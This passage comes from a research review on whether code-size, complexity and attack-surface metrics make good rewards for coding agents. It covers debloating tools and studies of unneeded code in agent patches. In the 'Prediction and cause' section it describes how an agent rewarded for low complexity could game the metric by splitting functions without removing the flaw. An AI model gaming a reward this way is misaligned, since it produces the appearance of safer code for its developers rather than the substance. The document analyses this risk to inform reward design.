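The same metric would be right more often on tasks where mistakes are common. If 10% of patches were vulnerable, about 26% of the patches it flagged would be vulnerable. Access control repairs may be such tasks, since up to 14% of Claude Code's patches failed on one dimension in the study described earlier. A developer who wanted to try such a penalty would do better to apply it to those repairs than to every bug fix.

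### Simple metrics and trained detectors

One alternative is to train a model to recognise vulnerable code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with 23 simple measures, including cyclomatic complexity, loop counts and the number of local variables. It used a dataset of 224,533 C and C++ functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable, and measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. For example, a detector that finds 20% of the vulnerable functions, and is right about 20% of the functions it flags, scores 20.

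A classifier that used only the simple measures scored 20.3. The best of five language models fine-tuned for the task scored 20.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Random guessing scored 4.4. The classifier kept over 90% of its score when it used only the number of local variables, probably partly because that number reflects length, since long functions tend to have more variables.

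This result reflects the weakness of those detectors as much as the strength of the metrics. GPT-4o, the most capable general model in the comparison, scored 5.3 without any training for the task. Current models are far more capable, so the result doesn't show a limit on what a language model can find.

Weissberg and colleagues also checked whether the detectors were reacting to the same properties that the metrics measure. They took earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history and compared the change in the metrics with the change in each detector's prediction. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variation in the best detector's predictions, but close to zero for the two largest detectors. Real edits change many things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one metric. Still, it suggests that a reward based on a small learned detector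 could partly favor short functions.

### New vulnerabilities in AI-written fixes

The field studies all concern code that people wrote. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) looked for new vulnerabilities in patches that language models and agents wrote for SWE-bench issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. Meta's Llama 3.3 attempted all 21,294 issues. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano and four agent systems (OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, HoneyComb and SWE-agent) attempted the 2,294 in the test set.

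The researchers ran three static analysers on the changed files before and after each patch and kept only new warnings. They discarded any file that fewer than two tools had flagged and inspected the rest by hand. Llama's patches contained 135 confirmed new vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the human developers' patches for the same issues. These counts are conservative, because six of the 60 discarded warnings that the team reviewed pointed to newly added insecure code.

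The table compares vulnerable patches with all patches from the same system. Each cell gives the average for vulnerable patches first.

| System | Issues with a new vulnerability | Files changed | Lines of Python | Cyclomatic complexity per function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 131 | 1.72 vs 1.25 | 1,741 vs 2,218 | 2.88 vs 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 2.00 vs 0.98 | 320 vs 524 | 4.21 vs 3.65 |
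| OpenHands | 11 | 344.27 vs 11.38 | 1,219 vs 1,591 | 4.02 vs 4.51 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 1.33 vs 1.07 | 387 vs 1,295 | 7.35 vs 4.30 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 1.50 vs 1.46 | 1,591 vs 1,764 | 6.47 vs 4.36 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 5.75 vs 3.02 | 2,104 vs 1,616 | 3.80 vs 4.41 |

Vulnerable patches changed more files in all six systems, though only Llama and OpenHands had enough cases for a statistical test. Complexity was higher for vulnerable patches in three systems and lower in three. Their lines of code were lower in five of the six, but I would not treat this as evidence against preferring small patches, because the line count does not measure patch size. Sajadi and colleagues had the two standalone models write out complete files, so a one-line fix in a long file counts as a long output. The agents' figures appear to be whole-file lengths too, since AutoCodeRover changed about one file per patch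 but averaged 1,295 lines.

The file counts are also hard to interpret, because a patch that changes more files has more chances to contain a flaw, just as a longer file does. Even if every changed file carried the same risk, the average vulnerable patch would touch more files than the average patch. The difference would equal the variance in the number of files per patch divided by the mean. For Llama, a standard deviation of about 0.77 files would be enough to produce the whole gap between 1.25 and 1.72. The OpenHands average is based on only 11 issues, and one of those patches ran to more than 500,000 lines. Sajadi and colleagues add that the static analysers have more opportunities to produce matching warnings in heavily modified files, which could also inflate the association.

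Individual cases show more about how the flaws arose. In one, the web framework Django was producing invalid database queries because a sorting instruction was in the wrong place. The human developer removed the instruction before running the check. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query system and assembled the query as raw text, which could let an attacker insert database commands. Replacing a safe mechanism that the agent could have reused both made the rewrite larger and introduced the vulnerability.

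The reviewers confirmed a different mistake in 39 of Llama's patches, which passed text to a function such as Python's `eval()` that runs the text as code. In one project, the human developers had carefully restricted what the text could contain, but Llama's version did not. Because a call to `eval()` is very short, it would often score better than the safe alternative if patches were judged only on size and complexity.

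### Prediction and cause

Complexity, size and churn can predict vulnerabilities without causing them. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that some kinds of software, such as binaries that connect to the internet, are more likely to have vulnerabilities. Code that reads complicated data from strangers may be long because the data is complicated, but vulnerable because strangers control the data, which they would still do if the code were shorter.

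The labels can also mislead. Researchers can only count a file as vulnerable if somebody found a flaw in it, and people may look harder at large, frequently changed files. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their data leaves out undiscovered vulnerabilities, and leave the causes of their correlations to future work.

The kind of task also affects patch size. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests touched 30.3 files on average, nearly twice as many as their other pull requests. If developers penalised patches for the number of files they touched across all tasks, security work would be penalised most. GRPO avoids part of this problem because it compares attempts at the same task, but it would not help if the most thorough attempt at a security task was also the largest.

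Even where complexity does cause flaws, an agent can lower the score without removing the cause. The export function has a cyclomatic complexity of 3 with the ownership check added. If the agent moves the check into a helper function, each of the two functions can have a complexity of 2, which lowers both the highest and average scores without changing the program's behavior. A low score may reflect careful design in human code, but once agents are rewarded for low scores, it can just as well reflect an agent that has learned to split functions.

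An experiment could separate these possibilities by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with a penalty on size or complexity, and counting new vulnerabilities in the patches that pass the task tests. None of the studies above did this. Sajadi and colleagues suggest capping patch size and the number of files an agent may change, but say someone still needs to test whether such caps reduce vulnerabilities.

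## Does reducing exposed code make software harder to attack?

Deleting code removes any flaws in it, and researchers have removed known vulnerabilities from real programs this way. However, their tools also deleted error handling and security checks, because the tests used to decide what to keep rarely ran that code. The evidence for attack surface scores is weaker. Vulnerabilities cluster in exposed code, but nobody seems to have shown that lowering a program's score leads to fewer successful attacks.

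### Tests of the Manadhata-Wing metric

Manadhata and Wing also looked at security patches for Firefox and ProFTPD, and most of the patches lowered the attack surface score.

None of these tests measured how often attackers succeed. The survey showed that experienced administrators share some of the metric's assumptions, but those assumptions could still be wrong. The bulletins cover how serious a vulnerability is once it exists, so they can't show that programs with more entry points have more vulnerabilities. When Microsoft's staff rated each flaw, they presumably also considered what an attacker would gain and what access the attack required. If so, the ratings would match the metric partly because both are based on the same reasoning.

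The patches suggest that fixing vulnerabilities tends to lower the score. A reward would work only if lowering the score also tends to remove vulnerabilities. But a coding agent could lower the score by deleting a route that had no vulnerabilities.

A more direct test would compare the scores of many programs with the number of vulnerabilities people later found in them. Manadhata and Wing planned such a comparison and counted how often public databases mentioned ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. Two servers are too few, since a score unrelated to security would rank them correctly half the time. The number of reports also depends on how many people use a program and how closely researchers examine it.

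### Crash records and call graphs

*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* treats any code that appears in crash records as exposed, because users' activity evidently reached it. This method marked 48.4% of Windows 8 binaries as exposed, and they contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a marked binary had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as an unmarked one. On Firefox, the method marked 8.4% of files, which contained 72.1% of the vulnerabilities.

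This could help a security team decide where to look, but it did little to identify which binaries were vulnerable. Prediction models restricted to the exposed part of Windows identified 10% of the vulnerable binaries, compared with 7% for models covering all of Windows. For vulnerable source files, the share rose from 2% to 5%.

Crash records are also biased towards code that people run often and that fails visibly. The export route in the file-storage example returns a stranger's file without crashing, so it might never appear in crash records. And researchers often find vulnerabilities by making programs crash, so code that crashes easily may have more *known* vulnerabilities partly because they are easier to find there.

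Analysts can also locate exposed code by using a call graph, a map of which functions call which, to measure how far each function is from an entry point. Nuthan Munaiah and others did this and found that vulnerabilities were near the attack surface, according to the review of definitions by Theisen and colleagues.

Munaiah and Andy Meneely then tried random walks, in which an imaginary attacker starts at an entry point and follows function calls at random. The functions the attacker reaches most often count as the most exposed. A progress report, CPS-VO's *Attack Surface and Defense-in-Depth Metrics* (2015), states that the measure improved when developers fixed a vulnerability and got worse when they introduced one. This finding is more relevant to a reward than the crash study because it compares a program before and after a change. But the report gives no figures, and developers made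 those changes to fix flaws or add features. A change made only to improve the measure might not make the program safer.

### Vulnerabilities from libraries

A program's vulnerabilities may be in code its developers wrote or in libraries they installed. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of debloating research, outside libraries increase the attack surface because each brings its own dependencies and vulnerabilities.

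A program that uses fewer libraries is generally less likely to inherit a flaw from one. In the study by Singla and colleagues, about 2% of the dependencies that agents and humans added or updated had a publicly known vulnerability. If each library independently had a 2% chance of containing one, a program with 50 libraries would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>) of including at least one vulnerable library.

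An attacker may not be able to reach an inherited flaw, though. If the file-storage service installs a document library only to count pages, a flaw in the library's printing code might never matter.

Counting only inherited flaws also favours programs that avoid libraries. Their developers have to write the same functions themselves, and flaws in that code won't appear in public databases until somebody finds them. A program with few libraries could therefore have fewer known vulnerabilities but more unknown ones. A fair comparison would count both inherited flaws and those in the developers' own code, in programs that do the same job with and without a given library. The argument against adding a library is simplest when the task doesn't need it, as with Patch B.

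### How Chisel cuts programs down

Debloating, the automatic removal of code that a program's users do not need, is the closest existing test of optimising for a smaller attack surface. *Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a debloating tool called Chisel.

A user gives Chisel a program and a script that compiles it and runs tests. Chisel then looks for the smallest version that passes. If |*P*′| is the size of a candidate version and *O*(*P*′) is the result of the script, the goal is:

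*P*\* = arg min |*P*′|, subject to *O*(*P*′) = true

Chisel tries to make the program as small as possible, and only the script limits what it may delete. Finding the smallest version is impractical for large programs, so Chisel stops once removing any single remaining element would make the script fail.

The search builds on delta debugging, an older method that splits a program into pieces. Delta debugging tests each piece alone, then the program without each piece, and splits more finely if nothing passes. Most attempts fail. In one example, it ran the test script 16 times to find the two functions a program needed out of eight.

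Chisel needed 10 runs because it uses earlier attempts to train a decision tree that predicts which combinations of parts will pass, then tries promising ones first. Heo and colleagues frame this as reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a version that has nothing left to remove. Unlike a coding agent, Chisel starts learning from scratch for each program and can only delete code.

The researchers ran Chisel on ten Unix utilities with 172,304 statements. About two thirds of these were in functions that the programs could never reach, mostly from a shared library. Deleting this unreachable code makes a program much smaller without closing any route an attacker could use to send it data. Chisel removed 89% of the remaining 55,848 statements, which left 6,111. BusyBox, a package of utilities written to be small, supports the same options with 4,729 statements, so most of what Chisel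 removed was probably unnecessary for those options.

Each of the ten utilities had a known vulnerability, and Chisel removed it in six of them. Four of the six flaws were in features the user had not asked to keep. The other two, in `date` and `tar`, were in features the user wanted. Because Heo and colleagues chose programs with known vulnerabilities, we can't use their result to estimate what share of vulnerabilities debloating would remove in general.

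In `tar`, which packs and unpacks archives, Chisel removed a safeguard along with the flaw. A file name in an archive can contain `../`, which can point outside the folder where the user is unpacking. `tar` had code to clean up such names, but a mistake in it let a malicious archive overwrite important files, such as the one that stores encrypted passwords. The official fix skipped those names. Chisel instead deleted the clean-up code and the ability to overwrite existing files. This stopped the known attack, but an archive could now place new files outside the folder, which the clean-up code was supposed to prevent.

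Heo and colleagues also ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random input, on the reduced programs. It crashed `grep` and `bzip2` within 10 minutes. In `grep`, which searches text, Chisel had deleted the code that enlarges a block of memory when it fills up, because no test input was long enough to fill it. Longer input overran the block, a common kind of vulnerability in C programs. They added the crashing inputs to the test script and ran Chisel again. The fuzzer found no crashes in the new `grep` in three days.

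### What Chisel's tests missed

*RAZOR* (Qian, Hu et al., 2019) tested Chisel's versions of the same ten utilities on test cases from Chisel's developers. Seven failed at least one test. `gzip` got stuck in a loop, `date` crashed, and `grep` found matching text without printing it. *RAZOR* traces some of these failures to the script Chisel used to check its reduced programs. The script counted timeouts as passes, so it could not catch endless loops. It also discarded the programs' output, so it could not detect missing output.

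They then examined 16 vulnerabilities from the utilities' histories. Chisel removed six but brought back three that developers had already fixed, two in `bzip2` and one in `grep`, because it deleted the fixes. Security fixes often add a check for unusual input, as Patch A does, and ordinary tests rarely contain unusual input. Qian and colleagues also list the original `sort` as not vulnerable to the flaw that Heo and colleagues said Chisel removed.

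Their own tool, Razor, works on compiled programs. It keeps the instructions that run during the tests, then adds code that seems related, with four settings for how much to add. The strictest adds no instructions and only permits new jumps between those that already ran. The loosest also keeps untested paths that call library functions similar to ones the tests used. For example, the tests for the file-deletion utility `rm` used one text-comparison function, and this setting kept a path that used a similar one.

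Qian and colleagues tested the reduced programs on new inputs that used the same features. When Razor kept only the code that had run, it removed 79% of the code, but all ten utilities failed on some inputs, and `grep` failed on all 38. With the setting that kept the most extra code, none failed, and Razor still removed about 66%.

| Result on the ten utilities | Chisel | Razor |
| --- | --- | --- |
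| Code removed | 83% | 66–79% |
| Utilities that failed the supplied tests | 7 | 0 |
| Known vulnerabilities removed | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed vulnerabilities brought back | 3 | 0 |

Razor's developers ran this comparison themselves, and their test on new inputs focused on crashes, so it would miss many wrong outputs. But their explanation of Chisel's failures is convincing, because Heo and colleagues had already seen the same kind of fault in `grep`.

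### Why counts of attack fragments can mislead

Debloating researchers often measure security by counting gadgets, which are short sequences of machine instructions already in a program. An attacker who takes control of a program, perhaps through a memory error, can chain gadgets to do damage without inserting new code. Chisel reduced the number of gadgets in its ten utilities by 66%.

Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, argued that the number of gadgets matters less than what they can do, because an attacker may need only one for each step of an attack. They compared programs before and after debloating in 21 cases, nine with Chisel and 12 with their own tool, CARVE. In every case the number of gadgets fell, but at least a third of the remaining ones were new. Deleting source code creates new gadgets because it changes how the compiler arranges the remaining instructions.

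In four cases, all with CARVE, the new gadgets enabled kinds of operation that the original program's gadgets did not. For example, the heaviest cut to libcurl, a data-transfer library, removed 40% of its gadgets but raised the number of available kinds of operation from nine to 10, out of the 11 that Brown and Pande associate with practical attacks. In a lighter cut to libcurl, Brown and Pande undid most of the harm by restoring two families of protocols, so removing less code was safer in that case.

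An attacker can use gadgets only after finding another flaw, so their number is a weak measure of how exposed a program is. Gadgets are also irrelevant to broken access control, where an attacker requests a restricted file and the program returns it. A gadget count would therefore be a poor reward for an agent that works on web applications.

A tool that minimises size can also leave attack surface that could have been removed. In *Program Debloating via Stochastic Optimization*, Xin, Kim and colleagues built Debop, which balances program size, attack surface and the ability to handle inputs beyond the tests. Debop achieved 82–86% of Chisel's size reduction, but reduced the attack surface by 7–13% more on the researchers' own measure.

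### Newer tools have similar problems

Test-based evaluations can't detect the loss of code that no test runs, and neither can the tools they evaluate. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* by debloating 11 programs by hand. Two researchers worked on each program separately and agreed closely about what to keep. They kept error handling as well as the code for the chosen feature. Bilal and colleagues then compared these hand-debloated versions with the output of automatic tools.

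| Tool | How it decides what to keep | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chisel | Tests | 73% | 10% |
| Blade | Tests | 71% | 9% |
| Cov | Tests | 55% | 24% |
| Cov<sub>A</sub> | Tests and static analysis | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% | 85% |
| Trimmer | Static analysis | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% | 80% |

(The figures are averages over the programs each tool could process. They count lines for the first four tools and whole functions for the last three, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.)

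None of the tools did well on both measures. Those relying on tests deleted most of the code the researchers considered necessary, while those relying on static analysis broke little but left most of the unneeded functions in place.

Chisel deleted the code that sets safety options in `rm` and a check that the list of files was valid. Blade deleted the locks in `sort` that stop parallel tasks from corrupting shared data. It also removed a guard that keeps `rm` out of parent folders. Blade then ran the tests on the damaged `rm`, which deleted a system folder and crashed the debloating run. Razor could not be scored in the same way, but Bilal and colleagues found that it had also broken the logic of `sort` by nesting two steps that should run independently.

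More tests would have prevented some of these cuts, but probably not all of them. `mkdir`, which creates folders, has code that reports an error when the operating system refuses a request. A test might have to simulate a broken disk to run that code, and none of the existing test suites does this. The same problem could affect web applications. In *Less is More*, Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) debloated PHP applications by recording which code ran in response to a large set of user requests. If none of those requests triggered a particular check, it could look unnecessary.

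Bilal and colleagues also cite *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* by Michael Brown and colleagues (2023), which compared ten tools on 20 programs. Only 13% of attempts produced a sound program.

### Which exposure measures have causal support?

The strongest causal evidence is for removing or disabling vulnerable code. Chisel and Razor removed known vulnerabilities from existing programs. Microsoft achieved a similar effect in Windows Server 2003 by disabling PCT without deleting any code. However, these cases all involve known vulnerabilities, and they don't show how many unknown flaws a cut removes or how much harder an attacker would have to work.

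Even without an experiment, there is a clear reason to expect that removing an entry point makes software harder to attack, because an attacker can't send data through a route that doesn't exist. The benefit is smaller if another route leads to the same code. The exact values of a Manadhata-Wing score don't have comparable support, because no study reviewed here tested whether a program that scores 300 suffers fewer attacks than one that scores 400.

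Crash records and call graphs help find risky code, but the crash studies are correlational, and the random-walk results don't show that improving the measure prevents attacks. The number of libraries is a reasonable warning sign for inherited flaws, but it doesn't cover flaws in the code developers would write instead. Gadget counts have the least support, since Brown and Pande found cases where the count fell but attackers gained new options.

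For a coding agent, the case for reducing exposed code is strongest when its own patch adds entry points and libraries that the task doesn't require. Leaving out Patch B's debug route makes the service less exposed without deleting any existing safeguard, whereas Chisel removed old code without certainty that it was safe to remove.

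## How much unneeded code do coding agents write?

Coding agents change more than twice as many lines as developers do for the same task, but most of the extra lines are tests and documentation. On average, about 11% of the blocks of code in a successful patch are unneeded, meaning the patch still passes the task tests without them. Researchers disagree about whether this code is left over from the agent's search for a fix or added with the fix itself. None of their studies measured attack surface, so we don't know how many entry points, libraries or permissions deleting the unneeded code would remove.

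### Larger patches, mostly because of tests

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compares successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' own fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more lines, touched 13% more files and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity.

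Systems that repeatedly revised their patches exceeded the developers' line counts by 406% on average, compared with 96% for systems that did not. Systems that explicitly told the model to keep its patch small exceeded the developers' counts by about as much (209%) as systems without that instruction (191%). These systems differ in many other ways, and some of their designers may have added the instruction because their patches were already bloated, so the comparison can't isolate the instruction's effect.

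In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) got a similar figure with newer models. They studied 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, all run in GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. The ratio was 1.09 without test files and 0.86 for code alone.

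The figure of 2.33 is partly an artefact of the benchmark. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fixes, so the comparison counts the agents' tests but not the developers'. Goel and colleagues classed an edit as extra if it changed tests or was not needed to pass the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these extra edits were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation, and 5% to comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where the tasks add whole features, 58% were to code.

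A reward that penalised every changed line would therefore often penalise tests, and the agents' tests seem worth having. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code and checked which tests caught them. The agents' new tests caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the task tests. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the task tests missed.

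### Removing one block at a time

To find out which code a patch needs, Goel and colleagues split it into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, counting a new file as one block. They then restored the original lines of one block, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task tests. If the tests failed, the block was needed.

Suppose an agent adds the missing ownership check to the file-storage service's export route, a similar check to the preview route, and a limit on the length of file names. If the tests cover only exports, only the export check counts as needed, even though the preview check might also stop an attack.

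On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11.3% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 13.6% in a developer's patch. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, the averages were about 20% for agents and 21.5% for developers.

Averaging over patches understates how much code is unneeded, because many patches have only one code block. That block always counts as needed, since removing it would bring the bug back. Across all patches combined, about 26% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers'.

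The method can err in both directions. Weak tests make useful code look unneeded, as with the preview check. But if an agent adds an unnecessary function and a line that calls it, removing only the function breaks the program, so the function looks needed. Goel and colleagues have not yet asked human reviewers whether they would remove these blocks.

They compared the results with the developers' fixes by checking which blocks lay outside every function the developer had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the removal test scored 0.718 at identifying these blocks, and block size scored 0.478. Large blocks were therefore no more likely than small ones to lie outside the changed functions, which is evidence against basing rewards on size alone.

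### What the unneeded code does

Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they probed changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs that the task's tests did not cover. To check each block, they had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write short scripts that ran the changed code with and without it. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, found changes in 81% of a sample of 388 blocks, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol on the same blocks.

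They also ran the scripts on the developer's version of the program:

- For 35% of the blocks, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch. The agent had written something that the developer also wanted but the tests did not check.
- For 45%, the developer's version behaved as if the block were absent. The agent had changed something that the developer left alone.
- For 8%, the evidence was mixed or the developer's version matched neither.
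- For 11%, the scripts found no difference.

Goel and colleagues used these results in a stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if the developer's version shares its behaviour. The table shows the average share of code blocks each check counts as needed.

| What makes a block needed | Agents | Developers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task tests fail without it | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 points |
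| The tests fail, or the developer's version shares its behaviour | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 points |
| The tests fail, or it changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 points |

Under the stricter check, the agents go from slightly better than developers to clearly worse. However, this check favours developers because it compares their patches with themselves, so any block in them that changes behaviour automatically matches the developer's version. The last row removes this advantage by counting every change in behaviour as needed, and the agents are again slightly better.

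Whether agents over-edit more than developers therefore depends on how we treat behaviour that nobody asked for. The scripts found 1,586 blocks that made changes the developer's version did not, or roughly one for every four patches. Some of these could be extra security checks and others new ways into the program. Researchers could sort them by counting routes, libraries and permissions with and without each block, but Goel and colleagues did not.

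### Do better models leave less of it?

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's resolve rate was almost unrelated to the share of its code that was needed (rank correlation −0.10). Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved about the same share of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Better models also solve harder tasks, which might need longer patches, but the correlation was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared each model with others on the same tasks. With only 17 models, the exact size of the relationship is uncertain. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in patch size. The 12 systems that solved the most tasks exceeded the developers' line counts by 223% on average, compared with 118% for the 12 that solved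 the fewest. These results give little reason to expect the problem to go away as agents get better at passing tests.

### How TRIM shortens a patch

Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, call removable code "code slop" and measure it in lines. If *P* is the agent's patch and *P*\* is the shortest patch that still completes the task and can be made by deleting parts of *P*, then:

slop(*P*) = length(*P*) − length(*P*\*)

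Length here means patch size. Under this definition, whether code is slop depends on whether the task needs it, not on how tidy or convoluted it is. The definition also covers edits that can only be removed together, such as an unnecessary function and the line that calls it.

Finding *P*\* exactly is impractical, because a patch with 20 separate edits has over a million possible subsets. The researchers' tool, TRIM, narrows the search by using the agent's editing history. It groups the edits into rounds, where a round is everything the agent changed between one test run and the next. It then works through three stages:

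1. Remove each round in turn, starting with the latest. If the tests still pass and the patch is shorter, keep the removal.
2. Do the same for each file, taking all the remaining edits to that file together.
3. Do the same for each remaining edit.

TRIM repeats each stage until it finds nothing more to remove. In one case, an agent had changed 21 lines over three rounds to fix a memory leak in the Linux kernel. TRIM removed the first two rounds and two of the three edits in the last, leaving three lines that matched the developer's fix.

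Mathai and colleagues tested TRIM mainly on Live-kBench, a set of 534 kernel crashes. The table shows how much TRIM shortened the patches of four agents, and how much of that reduction came from its first stage alone. The last two columns give the share of the 534 crashes for which the agent's patch stopped the crash and a language model judged it equivalent to the developer's fix.

| Agent | Total reduction | Reduction from whole rounds | Equivalent before | Equivalent after |
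| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrashFixer | 32.9% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 23.4% |
| OpenHands | 26.6% | 13.3% | 21.5% | 20.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 26.0% | 17.4% | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| SWE-agent | 17.9% | 5.6% | 23.0% | 22.9% |

Delta debugging, the older method that Chisel builds on, removed about as much from CrashFixer's patches as TRIM (31.5%). But it needed twice as many test runs, and each run on the kernel takes about half an hour.

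Mathai and colleagues describe the loss of correctness as negligible. For OpenHands, the drop of 1.1 percentage points took the number of equivalent patches from 115 to 109, a fall of about 5%. The measure also reveals little about the other patches, which are the large majority. When TRIM shortened a kernel patch, its only test was the program that had triggered the crash. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), who built Live-kBench, warn in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* that such a test lets through many patches that stop the crash but break something else. In their trials, agents stopped 74% of crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of the patches closely matched the developer's. If TRIM deleted a useful safeguard from a patch that was never equivalent, the count of equivalent patches would not show it.

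The test on SWE-bench Verified was stronger because the researchers checked the results against hidden tests that TRIM could not use. After TRIM processed 330 successful patches by SWE-agent, 327 still passed. TRIM left 237 of those 327 unchanged, so it broke three of the 93 patches it shortened, or about 3%.

Mathai and colleagues want smaller security fixes partly because they add less unnecessary attack surface. But TRIM minimises the number of lines, and Mathai and colleagues did not check whether the lines it removed had exposed any attack surface.

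### Where does the unneeded code come from?

Mathai and colleagues attribute the unneeded code to the agent's search for a fix. The agent leaves speculative edits and abandoned attempts in the patch because it has no reason to remove them once the tests pass.

Goel and colleagues initially expected something similar, and registered a prediction that debugging steps would account for at least 40% of unneeded code blocks. They then replayed each agent's edits to find the last step that wrote each block, and labeled that step's purpose using simple rules and a language model. Steps for exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing a hypothesis counted as debugging. On SWE-bench Verified, debugging steps produced only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, or 3.9%. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83%, and steps that revised it produced 11%. On DeepSWE, debugging steps produced 3.7%.

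The debugging share was 25.7% across blocks of every kind, which is what the registered prediction covered. But nearly all of the debugging blocks were regression tests that the agent had written before the fix, and few people would call those leftovers. Very little debugging code stayed in the patch, though what did stay was often unneeded.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. If an agent tries a fix, fails the tests, and leaves the attempt in place while adding a second fix that works, Mathai and colleagues would call the first attempt a remnant of the search. Goel and colleagues would count it as part of writing the fix, since the agent wrote it as a solution. They also credit each block to the last step that touched it, so a debugging edit that the agent later polishes counts as part of the fix. Counting revisions as debugging too would have raised the debugging share to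 14.8%.

TRIM's results suggest that abandoned attempts explain only some of the unneeded code. Removing whole rounds accounted for between about a third (SWE-agent) and two thirds (mini-SWE-agent) of the total reduction. The rest came from rounds that also contained something the patch needed, as with the last two edits in the memory leak example. Mathai and colleagues did not label the purpose of the edits they removed, so even a round that was removed whole may have been an unnecessary addition rather than an abandoned attempt.

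Counting lines also makes leftovers look more important than counting blocks does. On SWE-bench Verified, 49.6% of the lines that TRIM removed were in temporary scripts, 35.8% in build and configuration files, and 11.5% in source code. But the temporary scripts came from at most 24 of the 327 patches. A script of several hundred lines dominates a line count, but Goel and colleagues would count it as one block.

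The amount of unneeded code also depends on the agent. Goel and colleagues studied recent models working through a commercial agent, and these models rarely revised a fix once they had written it. Most of TRIM's patches came from research agents running older models on kernel crashes, where the first attempt may fail more often. Luo and colleagues checked successful SWE-agent patches for extra edits to tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. They found such edits in 10 of 312 patches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 136 of 168 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all 201 with a small open model.

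An agent may also use up its token budget before it deletes its temporary files. SWE-agent asks the model to delete its temporary scripts before submitting. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that gives repair agents a description of how a program fails. When the tool was used with SWE-agent and the model Qwen3.5, most runs reached their token budget, and SWE-agent then submitted the existing changes without the final clean-up. Of the 282 patches, 206 contained leftover files. Counting those files raised the median patch size from 8 lines to 139. Leftover files were rare with the other agents tested and with SWE-agent using Claude Haiku 4.5.

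Neither team has run its method on the other's patches, which would be the best way to settle the question. For recent agents that finish their runs normally, the evidence favours Goel and colleagues, because they labelled the purpose of individual steps and got nearly the same result on two quite different benchmarks. Mathai and colleagues' explanation fits better when an agent needs many attempts or stops before it can clean up.

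Rewarding an agent for deleting temporary files, as Kuaishou does, would then remove little unneeded code if the agent already tidies up. To reduce the rest, developers would have to change how the agent writes the fix. Leftovers could still matter for security even if they are rare, since one forgotten debug route, as in Patch B, may give attackers more access than a hundred redundant lines elsewhere would.

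### Removing it afterwards

An agent could also remove unneeded code from its patch after writing it. Stopping earlier doesn't help much, because most of the unneeded code is already there when the agent's own tests first pass. When Goel and colleagues rewound 3,031 patches to that point, the number of code blocks fell by only 2%.

They then tried two ways of removing the unneeded code without the task tests, which an agent wouldn't normally have. In a *self-audit*, the model had to justify each block of its patch or remove it. In *test-based pruning*, a program removed each block in turn and left it out if the remaining tests still passed. The table uses the stricter check to decide which blocks were unneeded.

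| Method | Patches | Precision (removed blocks that were unneeded) | Recall (unneeded blocks that were removed) | Patches that still worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

When the models audited their own patches, they missed most of the unneeded code but broke few patches. They could partly distinguish useful extra code from unwanted code, removing 40.5% of the blocks whose behaviour was missing from the developer's version but only 14.7% of the blocks whose behaviour was also in that version.

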